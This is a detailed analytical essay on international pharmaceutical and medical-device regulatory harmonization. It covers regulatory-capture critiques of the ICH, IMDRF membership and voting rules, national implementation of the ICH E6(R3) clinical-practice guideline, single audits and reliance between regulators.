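Regulatory capture happens when an agency comes to put the interests of the companies it regulates ahead of the public's. In *Progress, innovation and regulatory science in drug development*, the sociologists John Abraham and Tim Reed made a detailed case that this had happened in the ICH, based on the toxicology standards it set in the 1990s. They concluded that regulators and large companies had used the language of scientific progress to justify weaker testing. They found it highly implausible that this served patients, who were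 supposed to benefit by getting innovative drugs sooner.

Companies still describe the ICH partly in these terms. EFPIA, the European industry association, calls its membership in the ICH an exceptional opportunity to ensure that regulation keeps pace with future innovations.

In *Pharmaceuticals, the state and the global harmonisation process*, Abraham (2004) argued that governments had become "competition states" whose regulators saw their main job as protecting their industry's position in world markets. This explanation does not require companies to have outvoted anyone, and the FDA's own words give it some support. When its acting commissioner called for harmonization in 1990, he said that American industry should not be at a disadvantage.

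The table lists the main changes that ICH critics have objected to. The last three are Abraham's examples, as Berman summarizes them.

| Requirement | Before | Under the ICH |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term toxicity studies in nonrodents | 6 or 12 months, depending on the authority | 9 months in most cases |
| Long-term cancer studies | Two rodent species | One species, plus a shorter test in a newer animal model |
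| Cancer studies and long clinical trials | FDA required cancer studies for drugs that patients take for over 3 months | Companies need not finish them before giving a drug to trial participants for over 3, or even 6, months |
| Minimum treatment in trials before a first application | 12 months | 6 months |
| Urgent reports of side effects | Most agencies wanted some reports of reactions that were already known | Generally not for reactions that are expected, minor or unrelated to the drug |

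### What the evidence on safety shows

Abraham's best numbers concern the length of clinical trials. Regulators had research showing that, in year-long trials, about a quarter of serious adverse reactions arose after the first six months, and about an eighth occurred for the first time in that period. The second figure is probably more useful, since a shorter trial could already have alerted doctors to reactions that appeared earlier. An eighth is still a lot to miss, although according to the same summary, American and Japanese regulators continued to expect some twelve-month data before approval, which would have caught some of these reactions.

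The change to cancer testing during trials raises a different problem. The company still does the study, but however informative it is, trial participants may take a drug for more than six months before anyone knows the result. They bear the extra risk, while the company saves time and avoids paying for long cancer studies of drugs that fail in early trials.

Urgent reporting is harder to judge. Reports of known or minor reactions can reveal that a problem is more common than people thought, but an agency that has to read all of them at once may take longer to notice a new and serious reaction. Berman's summary doesn't include figures on which effect was larger.

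Fernand Sauer, the European official who had helped found the ICH, replied that the tests were shortened after extensive consultation and scientific inquiry had shown the shorter ones to be adequate. He added that Europe and Japan had always considered the shorter tests adequate, so by his account the ICH had removed a requirement that only the United States had thought necessary.

The nine-month toxicity study only partly supports his reply. The regulators compared six-month and twelve-month results before shortening the American study, but they concluded only that nine months would, or could, have caught the effects that appeared late. They also lengthened the minimum for companies that had been doing only six months.

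All three regions had required long cancer studies in two species, so Sauer's argument about Europe and Japan does not apply to these studies. The case for dropping one species was that the results were a poor guide to cancer in people, even though a pair of studies took at least three years and more than 1,200 animals. But when the ICH replaced part of this testing with newer animal models, such as genetically modified mice, scientists knew little about how well those models would predict human cancer. Abraham and Reed (2003), in *Reshaping the carcinogenic risk assessment of medicines*, asked whether harmonization here served drug safety, the efficiency of companies and regulators, or both.

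The ICH has since gone further with an addendum that lets a company argue, from six kinds of existing evidence, that a two-year rat study would add nothing useful, and in some cases skip it. *EMA commentary on the ICH guideline for testing for carcinogenicity* (van der Laan, 2023) considers such a review in keeping with the ICH's mission, given the cost of these studies and the number of animals they use. By then, regulators could adopt a guideline over industry's objections, and they were still cutting back the same tests. This suggests that industry's formal powers were not the main reason for the earlier cuts. It doesn't refute Abraham, because regulators who had taken on the industry's goals would have kept cutting tests whoever had the vote.

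Some critics have made the opposite complaint, that ICH standards are too high. The WHO objected that the ICH increasingly relied on advanced technology that was expensive for manufacturers and had no demonstrated safety benefit. Large multinationals can absorb that cost more easily than small manufacturers, particularly those in developing countries, and if the small ones close, patients may lose access to cheap medicines. Reed studied this problem in Romania. Both complaints could be true, because a large drug company gains from less testing of its new products and from manufacturing standards that its smaller competitors can't afford.

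Berman reviewed these arguments and found it difficult to judge whether the guidelines were biased toward companies, reflected better science or were reasonable compromises between countries. The documents show that the ICH relaxed several requirements and that companies helped write the guidelines that relaxed them, but not that patients were worse off. That would require knowing whether drugs approved after shorter tests caused more harm that a longer test would have caught. If Sauer was right about earlier practice, comparing American patients with European and Japanese patients before the ICH might have helped, but neither side included such a comparison in the arguments Berman reports.

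It is also unclear what regulators would have written by themselves. People involved in the ICH, who had an obvious interest in saying so, told Berman that industry's scientists cared more about their reputations than their employers' profits, and that industry had only moderate influence. But if European and Japanese regulators had accepted shorter tests before the ICH existed, at least some of the reductions might have happened in a forum without companies.

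Berman thought reform could begin without an answer. She wanted industry scientists and patients to advise, but only regulators to make decisions. Banning industry scientists altogether would have deprived regulators of expertise. When the EMA tried stricter conflict-of-interest rules for its own advisers, it struggled to find experts on new types of medicine, so in 2010 it began to let company employees advise as expert witnesses. A forum of cosmetics regulators, set up in 2007, already worked much as Berman proposed, with only regulators as members and a regular dialogue with trade associations.

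She also wanted the ICH to be more open about how it chose its experts and to make them declare their financial interests. In October 2017 the ICH began publishing the names of its working group members, so outsiders can at least see which company scientists are helping to write a guideline.

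## Who may join and on what conditions

A regulator that joins the IMDRF starts without a vote. It can earn one by moving up from Affiliate Member to Official Observer and then to the Management Committee. The ICH has only two levels for regulators, observer and member, and the move between them can be much quicker. In both forums, a regulator has to implement some existing guidance before it can vote on new guidance.

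### The IMDRF's three levels

The numbers in the table come from *參與 2025 年第 28 屆國際醫療器材主管機關論壇 (IMDRF) 年會系列會議* (錢 and 林, 2025), a report by two Taiwan Food and Drug Administration officials on the forum's September 2025 meeting.

| Level | Members | Rights | Vote needed to join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliate Member | 29 | Attends open sessions and joins open working groups | Unanimous if possible, otherwise 75% |
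| Official Observer | 3, including the WHO | Also attends closed sessions | Unanimous if possible, otherwise 75% |
| Management Committee | 12 | Takes all decisions | Unanimous |

Three regional bodies, which represent groups of regulators, also belong to the forum without a vote.

To become an affiliate, a regulator must have implemented IMDRF documents or have a detailed plan to do so. It must also report on its progress every year. Under IMDRF's operating procedures, an affiliate can use the documents "in part or in whole" as the basis for its own rules. The committee holds a session at least once a year to hear from affiliates. In September 2025, they discussed how to set up a system for identifying devices and how to regulate products that combine a device with something else, such as a drug.

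An Official Observer can attend the closed sessions, where the committee discusses drafts and membership applications, but must keep what it hears confidential. The entry conditions are much stricter. An applicant needs a "mature or maturing" system for regulating devices, with laws that build substantially on GHTF and IMDRF principles and enough expertise to enforce them. It must have attended open sessions for two years and taken part in at least two working groups. The committee also looks for regional influence and an original contribution, such as guidance on a new technical problem.

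An observer normally needs three more years to gain a seat on the Management Committee. During that time it must attend every committee session, including teleconferences, and contribute to at least half of the working groups. It must again have regional influence, as well as the capacity to chair the forum and run the secretariat for a year, which includes hosting two meetings in person. This is a big job, since about 350 people came to the public days of the March 2026 meeting in Singapore and another 240 joined online, according to IMDRF's *Outcome Statement* (2026).

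A regulator with no history in the forum therefore needs at least five years to reach the committee. In exceptional circumstances, an expedited procedure shortens the observer period from three years to one. But the applicant must have contributed to two-thirds of the working groups over the previous four years, so the procedure mainly helps regulators that are already heavily involved. Work done on behalf of another jurisdiction can count. This would help an agency like the UK's, which took part through the EU before Brexit.

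### Switzerland's move to the committee

The Swiss regulator, Swissmedic, is the latest to reach the top level. In early 2025 it was one of four official observers, with Argentina, Saudi Arabia and the WHO. The Management Committee accepted its application at a closed session in Tokyo on 13 and 14 March, according to IMDRF (2025). The forum's terms of reference required all 11 of the committee's members at the time to agree.

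IMDRF published its current procedures 12 days after that session, so Swissmedic may have faced slightly different rules. Today, an observer in its position would have to apply at least two months before the session. It would then present to the committee its device laws, the IMDRF documents it has implemented or plans to implement, and how it meets each condition. It would also need to have attended about a dozen committee sessions over three years. The forum had eight working groups in September 2025, so an observer would have to contribute to four of them, and a committee member to six.

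The Swiss case suggests that the committee interprets "regional influence" generously. Switzerland has about nine million people, and its device rules closely follow those of the EU, which already has a seat. India and Indonesia have far more people but are still affiliates. However, population isn't a condition, and Indonesia joined only in September 2025.

### The ICH's shorter route

The ICH requires a shorter period of participation. Under its articles of association, to become a member, a regulator must have attended at least three Assembly meetings in the previous two years and appointed experts to at least two working groups. The Assembly normally meets twice a year, so a new observer could satisfy the attendance condition in about a year.

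The regulator must also have implemented three guidelines, which the ICH calls Tier 1:

- Q1, on testing how long a drug remains stable in storage
- Q7, on manufacturing active ingredients
- E6, on good clinical practice

A new member has five years to implement five more guidelines, known as Tier 2. Three of these deal with reporting side effects, one is a standard dictionary of medical terms, and one sets a common format for applications to sell a drug. It should implement all the remaining guidelines, known as Tier 3, as soon as it can.

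A new member of the ICH can reach its Management Committee in a year. China's drug regulator joined in June 2017 and announced the following January that it would apply the Tier 2 guidelines. The Assembly elected it to the committee in June 2018. By contrast, a regulator new to the IMDRF needs at least five years to get any vote.

The ICH's conditions are also easier to check. A regulator can count the meetings it has attended and tell whether it has rules based on Q7, although people can disagree about how fully it applies them. It doesn't have to prove regional influence or show that it could host a large conference. The ICH doesn't need the hosting condition because its members pay for a permanent secretariat.

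### Voting members in and out

When the IMDRF's committee can't agree unanimously on whether to admit an affiliate, observer or regional body, the chair can recommend admitting it with the support of 75% of the members. With 12 members, that means nine votes, so up to three regulators can object without blocking the application.

The committee seems to have used this fallback in March 2026, when it admitted the South-East Asia Regulatory Network as a regional body. IMDRF recorded a "sufficient majority" for this decision but wrote that the committee "agreed" to the other decisions. It named no objectors. Under IMDRF's terms of reference, closed-session discussions stay confidential unless all committee members agree to publish them.

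Suspending or expelling a member also takes a 75% vote, and a committee member cannot vote on its own case. The grounds are failure to do the work that membership requires, or behavior that seriously harms the forum's functioning or reputation. The committee first votes on whether to send a letter of concern, and the member has three weeks to reply before a vote on suspension. A suspended regulator loses access to all meetings and working groups, typically for six months. If it has made significant progress by then, the committee can extend the suspension once. Otherwise the committee votes on expulsion. In extreme cases the committee can expel a member without suspending it first, but the regulator can apply again at any time.

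One member can therefore keep a regulator off the committee, but removing a current member takes nine of the other 11. This may make members cautious about whom they admit, since a mistake is hard to undo.

The ICH Assembly decides on membership applications. It can vote if consensus fails, as it can on guidelines, so a single member can't normally keep a regulator out. Like any Swiss association, the ICH can expel members. Swiss law allows members to challenge a decision in court if it breaches the association's articles. A regulator facing expulsion from the IMDRF can reply to the committee, but the forum's procedures do not provide for an outside appeal.

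### Rivals on the same committee

China and Russia sit on the IMDRF's Management Committee with the United States, the EU, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Switzerland and the UK. *IMDRF Publishes Report on Implementation of IMDRF Guidance* (Pugh and Loh, 2026) listed the same 12 members in September 2026, so Russia still had its seat more than four years after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

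Russia and China still take part in the forum's public work. 錢 and 林 report that at the September 2025 meeting, Russia's regulator described a system that uses secure codes to trace certain devices, and China's described reforms to encourage new products, especially brain-computer interfaces. Regulators can discuss these topics without revealing much that a rival could use. A member can also opt out of a document if it has to, so no government needs to worry that its rivals will set its device rules.

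The unanimity rule lets any committee member bring foreign policy into the forum. Taiwan has been an affiliate since 2023, and by September 2025 it had joined four of the eight working groups, as many as the IMDRF expects of an observer. If it applied for observer status, nine votes would be enough to admit it over China's objection, but a committee seat would need China's consent.

China might not object, because the same Taiwanese agency became a full member of the ICH in 2018 under the name "Chinese Taipei", when China's regulator was already a member. But any of a dozen governments can refuse an applicant to the IMDRF's committee.

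### From 17 members to 47

*IMDRF emphasizes engagement, governance reform in new strategic plan* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the IMDRF's membership grew from 17 to 47 in four years. Both totals cover every level of membership, including the WHO and the regional bodies. Affiliates must account for most of the growth, because they now outnumber the forum's entire membership four years earlier. The committee admitted seven affiliates in 2025. Regulators from Malaysia, Uzbekistan and Zanzibar joined in March, and IMDRF's *Outcome Statement* (2025) lists those from Colombia, Ghana, Indonesia and the Philippines as joining in September.

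The Management Committee has grown much more slowly, from the forum's seven founding jurisdictions in 2011 to 12 members in 2025. As a result, only about a quarter of the 47 members can vote.

IMDRF has acknowledged that its growth creates problems. In its strategic plan for 2026 to 2030, published on 19 December 2025, it promises a new governance structure and clearer roles for its committees. A subcommittee will propose the changes, and the Management Committee will decide whether to adopt them. Under the current procedures, the members of a subcommittee should come from the Management Committee, which can invite others only in exceptional cases, so the regulators that already have votes will both design the reform and decide on it.

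The plan may also give newer members more influence, because IMDRF intends to replace the GHTF documents it still relies on with updated versions of its own. Few of today's members helped write the originals. If the working groups for these revisions are open, affiliates can send experts to help rewrite the texts they had to accept when they joined.

### The Working Party's withdrawal

The Global Harmonization Working Party (GHWP), the largest of the regional bodies, withdrew on 24 June 2025, while individual regulators were joining. It began in 1996 as the Asian Harmonization Working Party. Regulators and industry representatives from the Asia-Pacific region set it up because the GHTF had left out most of Asia, according to Ramaley (2026) in *Regulatory Harmonization*. It has 38 member countries and regions, with nearly 60% of the world's population, according to its strategy for 2030 (GHWP,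 2025).

The GHWP does not appear to have publicly explained its withdrawal from the IMDRF. The official notice, IMDRF's *Voluntary Withdrawal of GHWP*, records only the withdrawal and its date, and the forum's rules let a member leave without giving a reason. The minutes of the GHWP's annual meeting that December, GHWP (2025), do not mention the withdrawal. The strategy the GHWP adopted at that meeting names the WHO and two international standards bodies as partners, but not the IMDRF.

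The two groups had been at odds for some time. The FDA joined the GHWP in December 2021, hoping to bring it closer to the IMDRF, and left in November 2023. In a letter to the GHWP's chair, Jinghe Xu, who was also a deputy head of China's regulator, FDA (2023) complained that the group's leadership was not diverse enough and its procedures lacked transparency. It also objected that the balance between regulators and industry in the working groups often led to projects that did not reflect the regulators' views. It accused the GHWP of copying other organizations' documents and changing them, which created the inconsistencies that harmonization is supposed to remove. The FDA still wanted the two groups to cooperate and invited Xu to the IMDRF's next meeting.

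The IMDRF's current procedures directly address the complaint about copying. A regional body must recognize IMDRF documents and provide training on them "without edits". If it thinks different content is necessary, it must discuss this with the IMDRF before publishing anything that conflicts with those documents. It must also notify the secretariat of new projects, drafts, final documents and training, and report on its plans every year. These rules would be awkward for the GHWP, which has published 66 technical guidelines of its own.

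The GHWP didn't fit the IMDRF's definition of a regional body very well either. The IMDRF expects such a body to consist of public authorities and represent most countries in a region, but the GHWP had members in Asia, Africa and the Americas, and companies took part alongside regulators.

The IMDRF published this edition of its procedures on 26 March 2025, and the GHWP left three months later. The new edition is a plausible cause, but the evidence is circumstantial, and some of the requirements may have been in earlier editions. In its letter, the FDA explains why it left the GHWP, but the GHWP may have had different reasons for leaving the IMDRF.

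Regulators can take part in both the IMDRF and the GHWP. Officials from China, Japan and South Korea, which all have seats on the IMDRF's committee, gave updates at the GHWP's December 2025 meeting. The GHWP's next chair heads Malaysia's device authority, which became an IMDRF affiliate nine months before that meeting.

### Founders and latecomers

The GHWP's origins point to an old complaint about these forums, that a small group of mostly rich countries writes the rules and other countries must accept them to join. RAPS's *FDA pulls out of medtech forum over divergent perspectives* described the IMDRF's members as mostly regulators from Western and developed countries. So many affiliates have joined that this description no longer fits, but the same regulators still hold the votes.

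Ramaley, who works for the device company Aseptico, argues that the FDA has kept the Management Committee fairly small to protect its own priorities, but he doesn't document this. The unanimity rule would let the FDA keep the committee small, but the other 11 members have the same power.

Ramaley's point about capacity is more convincing. The members of the GHTF had large, well-funded agencies, and the guidance they wrote suited them. He asks whether a regulator in Pakistan could evaluate a complex device that uses AI. He also thinks a joint program for auditing manufacturers, which combines the requirements of five regulators, is too expensive for smaller economies to use. The GHWP instead supported ordinary certificates for an ISO quality standard, which a regulator can check in a database for free. An approach like this might have had more support in the IMDRF if more small agencies had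 been able to vote.

The conditions are also stricter for applicants than for members. A Management Committee member can opt out of implementing a document it helped approve, but an applicant must show that it has implemented the forum's documents, or has a plan to, before it has any vote on them. This burden is light for affiliates, because they can use the documents in part, and heavier for would-be observers, whose laws must already build on the forum's principles.

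The main argument for entry conditions is that they protect the quality of the guidance. In a forum that works by consensus, every voting member can delay a document, so it makes sense to give votes to regulators that know the subject and intend to use the guidance. The conditions also give newcomers a reason to do the work and a way to earn a vote.

The GHWP is quicker and more welcoming. At its December 2025 meeting, members endorsed eight documents by simple majority and admitted Ethiopia after a recorded presentation by an Ethiopian official, both with applause. But a manufacturer can't tell from a simple majority which regulators will apply a document, and many of them may lack the staff to do so.

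The ICH's conditions are easier to defend on these grounds. Its Tier 1 guidelines date from before 2015, while the six founding parties still ran the organization, so newcomers had to accept rules that others had written. But they can get a vote in a year or two and use it to change those rules. Regulators that joined after the 2015 reform had votes when the Assembly adopted the new version of E6.

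The IMDRF asks more of its members than the quality of its work requires. An agency can understand devices very well without being able to host several hundred people twice in a year, and its regional influence has little to do with the quality of its advice. Attendance is also expensive for distant or poor countries, because members pay their own travel costs. The governance reform could let two regulators share the year as chair, or extend the 75% rule to committee seats. Neither change would lower the technical standard, but extending the rule would need the consent of regulators that now have a veto.

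## How nonbinding guidance becomes national practice

When the ICH's regulators adopted the main text of E6(R3), the guideline on good clinical practice, in January 2025, it had no legal force in any country. The title page of ICH's *Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2025) carries the standard wording that the text is "recommended for adoption" to regulators. Each regulator then had to fit it into its own legal system. The guideline is a recommendation in the United States, but in Japan much of it goes into an ordinance with the force of law. A company running one trial in both countries may be free to depart from a requirement in Chicago but have to follow the Japanese version of it in Tokyo.

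| Country or region | Route for E6(R3) | Applies from | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | FDA guidance | 9 September 2025 | Recommendation |
| European Union | EMA guideline, backed by a reference in the clinical trials law | 23 July 2025 | Companies must take it into account |
| United Kingdom | Amended regulations | 28 April 2026 | Principles bind all trials |
| China | Regulator's announcement, then revised national rules | 31 March 2026 for new trials | National rules are the basis for enforcement |
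| Japan | Revised ministerial ordinance and guidance | Still in preparation in early September 2026 | Ordinance binds, guidance does not |

### A recommendation in the United States

The FDA collected American comments on the draft of ICH E6(R3) in the summer of 2023 and announced its version on 9 September 2025 in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal. The notice includes the agency's usual statement that its guidance is not binding. Bieze (2025) reminded clinical researchers of this in *FDA Publishes ICH E6(R3)*.

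A company therefore commits no offense simply by departing from the guidance. But the FDA has binding regulations on informed consent, ethics committees and experimental drugs, which cover many of the same subjects. A company that ignores the guidance may break one of these regulations, and the FDA can then stop the trial. Even if the company obeys every regulation, it may fail to convince the FDA's reviewers that its data are reliable.

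### References in European and British law

Article 47 of the EU's 2014 Clinical Trials Regulation requires companies and investigators to follow the principles of good clinical practice and to take "appropriate account" of the ICH's guidelines on the subject. Because the regulation cites the guidelines without copying them, the EU did not need new legislation when the ICH revised E6.

A company running a trial in the EU has a legal duty to consider the E6(R3) guideline, and needs a reason it can defend to an inspector if it does something else. When a trial breaches the regulation, a member state can order changes, suspend the trial or revoke its authorization. The CRC Toolkit, a website for people who run trials, slightly overstates the guideline's force when it says E6(R3) became "legally effective" for new trials in the EU on 23 July 2025. The EMA has since combined the main text with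 Annex 2, on less traditional trials, according to the trade notice *EMA publishes Consolidated ICH E6(R3) Guideline*.

The UK has put the guideline's principles into its own legislation. The amended regulations took full effect on 28 April 2026, and the government's guidance page *Clinical trials for medicines* describes how they implement and enforce the principles. According to *UK Clinical Trials Regulations*, another trade notice, every trial has to follow the principles, but only trials that support an application to sell a drug have to comply with the full guideline. A university comparing two old drugs without planning to seek approval for either can therefore work under lighter rules than a company seeking approval for a new one.

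### Japan rewrites its ordinance

Japan's system is more formal. In a June 2026 briefing for companies and hospitals, the Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency (PMDA, 2026) described a hierarchy with the drug law at the top, a ministerial ordinance on good clinical practice below it, and guidance and notifications below that. A health ministry official at the briefing described the ordinance as the ICH's guideline made into law. MHLW's *「「医薬品の臨床試験の実施の基準に関する省令」のガイダンスについて」の改正について* (2021), a ministry notification, explains that the ordinance sets the standard and the guidance is a reference for meeting it.

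When a company applies for approval, the PMDA checks whether its trials complied with the ordinance. The ordinance sets the standard for the data in the application, so a serious breach could leave the company without the evidence it needs.

Japan's health ministry issued the original ordinance in March 1997, less than a year after the ICH approved the first version of E6. It put the second version into practice mainly through revised guidance and notices in July 2019, more than two and a half years after the ICH adopted it. Such notices are plain administrative documents. MHLW's *「臨床試験の一般指針」の改正について* (2022), for example, is a letter to prefectural health departments that introduces the ICH's related guideline on clinical studies, with the Japanese text attached.

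The third version requires changes to the ordinance itself. The ministry plans to add a chapter of basic principles and another on data quality. It also wants a single ethics committee to review each trial that involves several hospitals, instead of a separate committee at each hospital. It aims for at least 80% of such trials to have a single review within eight years of the new ordinance taking effect.

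Combining the ICH's text with this domestic reform has probably slowed both. In February 2026, Pharma Japan's *MHLW Pushes Back GCP Ordinance Revision to Summer* (2026) reported a delay, and the revision was still pending in June, according to Pharma Japan's *MHLW Official Urges Proper IRB Selection under New GCP Rules* (2026). In early September, 20 months after the ICH adopted the main text, PMDA's *E6(R3)(ステップ4)* web page still listed the guideline as awaiting implementation, and the notice containing the Japanese translation had yet to appear.

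### China sorts principles from details

China acted in two stages. On 22 December 2025, its drug regulator, the National Medical Products Administration (NMPA), announced that E6(R3) would apply to all drug trials that began on or after 31 March 2026, according to a summary by the research contractor Caidya (Van Leuven (2025), in *Global Regulatory Updates on Clinical Trials (December 2025)*). The NMPA's inspection center confirms the March date (CFDI (2026)). In June 2026, the NMPA and three other government departments issued revised national rules, to take effect on 1 September (China Daily's *China bolsters integrity of clinical trials* (2026)). For the five months between those two effective dates, new trials had to follow E6(R3) while the 2020 national rules were still in force.

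The revised rules, NMPA's *Good Clinical Practice for Drug Clinical Trials* (2026), take their authority from China's drug and vaccine laws. NMPA's *Question and Answer Document on Good Clinical Practice for Drug Clinical Trials* (2026) explains how the regulator divided up the ICH's text. It wrote the core principles into the national rules, which are the basis for enforcement. It left out operational details and recommended practices to allow some flexibility in how people run trials, and referred companies to the Chinese translation of E6(R3) for them.

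The NMPA also deleted its own chapters on trial protocols, the brochures that tell investigators about a drug, and essential documents, because E6(R3) already covered them. Chinese companies now have to consult an international guideline for details that used to be in their national rules. This is a stronger form of harmonization than copying the text, because it leaves China with less text of its own that could diverge from the ICH's.

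Inspectors then apply the rules by visiting trial sites and comparing the data in a company's application with the original records. The new inspection criteria, CFDI's *药品注册核查要点与判定原则（药物临床试验）* (2026), cite the national rules as a basis and E6(R3) as a reference. The NMPA's drug review center starts these inspections, so a company that skipped required steps is likely to face questions while it is seeking approval.

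### What countries add

A country can add to the ICH's text when adopting it. Before Australia adopted E6(R3) in December 2025, its regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), consulted on national annotations and a 12-month transition, according to Van Leuven. Under the TGA's two schemes for clinical trials, companies must follow the relevant guideline, which for medicines is the current version of E6 (TGA's *Good Clinical Practice (GCP) Inspection Program*). Australian rules thus make the ICH's text compulsory, with annotations on how to interpret it in Australia.

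Japan has required companies to send the ministry and participating hospitals comprehensive reports of individual side effects that occur abroad after a drug goes on sale there. The ministry acknowledges that this requirement is peculiar to Japan and proposes to send hospitals only the important cases. The PMDA also found that ethics committees were reviewing many documents that the ordinance does not mention and that varied between hospitals. Changing the ordinance will not remove these extra requirements unless the hospitals also drop them.

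National practice also differs because countries adopt the same guideline at different times. In the autumn of 2025, a company starting a trial in Germany had to take account of E6(R3), while its staff in Shanghai and Tokyo still worked under older rules. The company could apply the new guideline everywhere, but only as far as the older rules allowed.

### Why companies comply

The obvious reason companies follow a nonbinding guideline is that the regulators that wrote it also judge applications to sell drugs. *US FDA's Adoption of ICH E6(R3) Good Clinical Practice* (2025), by the law firm Sidley, urged companies to put the guideline into practice "now", three months after the FDA had published it as a recommendation. Law firms have a commercial interest in giving such advice, but it is the kind that companies hear.

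Japan provides better evidence. When its regulator, the PMDA, asked hospitals and companies what made trials difficult, each side complained that the other did too much. Some staff checked even trivial clerical errors because they did not want anyone to find a mistake. Others kept detailed records of minor corrections, just in case. The agency told companies not to ask hospitals for extra work because an inspector had criticized something ten years earlier. It had also heard that people still justified unexplained requests by saying an inspector would otherwise object.

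The PMDA's project looked at 54 of these problems and found 37 in at least 40% of the institutions it asked. Of these 37, six occurred only in Japan, 16 occurred abroad but led to more excessive work in Japan, and 15 were about as common elsewhere. The agency attributed the problems to poor communication and a poor understanding of trial protocols rather than to the rules themselves.

Fear of inspectors can evidently make people do more than the rules require, but it also makes them slower to use a guideline that allows them to do less. The second version of E6 encouraged companies to concentrate on the most serious risks instead of checking everything equally. Japan adopted it, but the PMDA says the approach did not spread, and expects that putting the third version into the rules would change little by itself. Someone who drops an unnecessary check takes a small personal risk, while the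 savings go mostly to the employer. Licensing power is therefore probably better at getting companies to adopt new precautions than to drop old ones.

None of this isolates the effect of licensing. Some of the staff told the PMDA that they did some work out of habit, even when they thought it was no longer necessary. A better test would compare how companies treat the same guideline under a regulator that can refuse their application and under one that can't, but all the regulators discussed here have a say in whether a drug goes on sale. Companies' incentives strongly suggest that licensing power is the main reason they comply, and their behavior provides some support for this.

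Companies also comply because they can use one set of data in several large markets. In its notice on E6(R3), the FDA writes that ICH guidelines have "substantially reduced duplicative clinical studies", prevented unnecessary animal studies and standardized applications. The FDA gives no figures, and as a founder of the ICH it is not a neutral judge. But the logic is sound, because a company that designs a trial around the common guideline has a better chance of using the results in the United States, Europe, Japan and China. A company also loses more by ignoring the guideline as more countries adopt it.

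This second reason depends partly on the first. A common set of data is valuable because each regulator can keep a company out of its market. If companies could sell drugs without approval, they would have much less reason to produce the data.

### Why regulators implement

Regulators also face pressure, because companies can choose where to run their trials. Japanese officials worry that companies tend to leave Japan out of international trials, which can mean that patients there get new drugs late or never. The PMDA's English-language material lists "Reduce Japan-specific regulations" as an aim (PMDA). In July 2026, the agency linked E6(R3) to its hope that Japan will take part in more global trials from early in a drug's development (PMDA).

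Japan's government changed its rules because it believed that differences in rules drive trials away. Japan's experience doesn't prove this, since the officials' example of why companies avoid the country is that its hospitals are slow to recruit patients, which a new ordinance may not fix. The NMPA gives a reason similar to Japan's for revising China's rules. It describes an increasingly global drug industry and China's growing share of the world's trials.

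Membership is a third possible cause, but the requirement to implement E6 before joining the ICH explains little about the countries here. The founding regulators never had to qualify, and China had been a member for more than seven years when the ICH adopted E6(R3). Regulators may worry that they would lose influence over future guidelines if they ignored the current ones, and it would be awkward for them to ask other agencies to accept changes to a text they don't use themselves. This is an inference, though, and Japan's long delay suggests that the pressure is not very strong.

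The desire to attract trials is the best supported of these explanations, because Japanese officials give it themselves. That desire probably also makes regulators more willing to adopt guidelines that reduce the work of running a trial than ones that add to it. E6(R3) is meant to reduce that work, and the FDA formally classified its version as deregulatory.

### One audit for several regulators

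Common guidance doesn't stop five regulators from sending five inspectors to the same factory. Device regulators dealt with some of this duplication through the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP), which grew out of the IMDRF. An independent auditing organization visits a manufacturer once and checks its quality management system, the procedures it uses to design and make devices and to handle complaints. The audit covers an ISO standard for such systems and the additional requirements of the participating countries. Five regulators run the program, and each uses the reports differently:

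| Country | Use of the audit report |
|---|---|
| Australia | Counts it as evidence that a manufacturer meets quality requirements |
| Brazil | Can accept it in place of its own factory inspection for higher-risk devices |
| Canada | Requires a certificate from the program before licensing any device above the lowest risk class |
| Japan | Can use it to replace some on-site inspections |
| United States | Accepts it in place of routine FDA inspections, but still inspects when it suspects a problem |

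Of the five countries, only Canada requires the audit. A manufacturer that wants to sell there has to pay for it anyway, so it may as well use the report in the other four. The program would probably attract fewer companies if no country required it.

The regulators can trust the reports because they supervise the auditors together. According to IMDRF's *Playbook for Medical Device Regulatory Reliance Programs* (2026), they jointly decide which auditing organizations to recognize, assess each one every year and write the program's procedures. Other regulators can use the reports or certificates without taking part in this work. In March 2026 the IMDRF handed over four of the documents that govern the program, noting that the program now had its own website and governance (IMDRF).

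The audit checks only the manufacturer's procedures. A factory with excellent procedures may still make a heart valve that doesn't work well, so regulators also have to examine the evidence on the device itself.

### Relying on another regulator's assessment

The single audit is one example of reliance, in which a regulator gives significant weight to another's work when making its own decision. Regulators do not need identical rules for this, although similar rules make it easier. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *IMDRF publishes regulatory reliance playbook, document on selecting adverse event terminologies* that the idea for an IMDRF playbook on reliance came up at a meeting in Washington in 2024. The forum approved the project that June and published the playbook about 20 months later, on 26 February 2026.

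The playbook describes three main types of reliance, including work-sharing and abridged review. In work-sharing, regulators do a job together, such as supervising the MDSAP's auditors. In an abridged review, a regulator uses another's assessment to shorten its own. Singapore, for example, offers this for devices that one of its chosen foreign regulators has already approved for essentially the same use. The manufacturer sends proof of the approval and a summary of the technical evidence. Singapore's regulator can ask for more and still makes the final decision.

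Recognition goes furthest, because the regulator accepts a foreign decision with little or no further review. The UK, for example, accepts some certificates that Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) issues to Australian manufacturers. Australian law lists foreign regulators whose approvals companies can use to support an application. The TGA may still audit the application, and the device must meet Australian requirements.

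Reliance can free staff at a small regulator for other work. Lawrence Tallon, head of the UK's medicines and devices regulator, has described a pragmatic approach to using its limited resources, and Al-Faruque reports that the agency wants to learn from other regulators when it evaluates new products. Reliance appeals to manufacturers because of its speed. The IMDRF advises regulators to offer a concrete benefit, such as a shorter review, and to keep another route open for companies that don't want to use reliance.

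In its workshop slides, IMDRF (2026) stresses that the playbook offers "considerations", not "requirements". Regulators can decide how much to rely on other regulators and end a program if it stops meeting their needs. To help them choose a partner, the forum publishes reports on how far its members have implemented its documents. The latest, from September 2026, lists each document as implemented, partly implemented or not implemented (Pugh and Loh).

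National law is often the first obstacle. Some laws require a regulator to make the final decision itself or to consider only evidence it has received and reviewed. Speakers at the IMDRF's workshop in March 2026 named legal limits as a barrier to reliance. The IMDRF advises regulators to start with what the law already allows. In one of its examples, a regulator could legally accept another regulator's audit results but not the other's review of a device's technical evidence. It began by accepting the audits and shortening its own reviews while it worked on changing the law.

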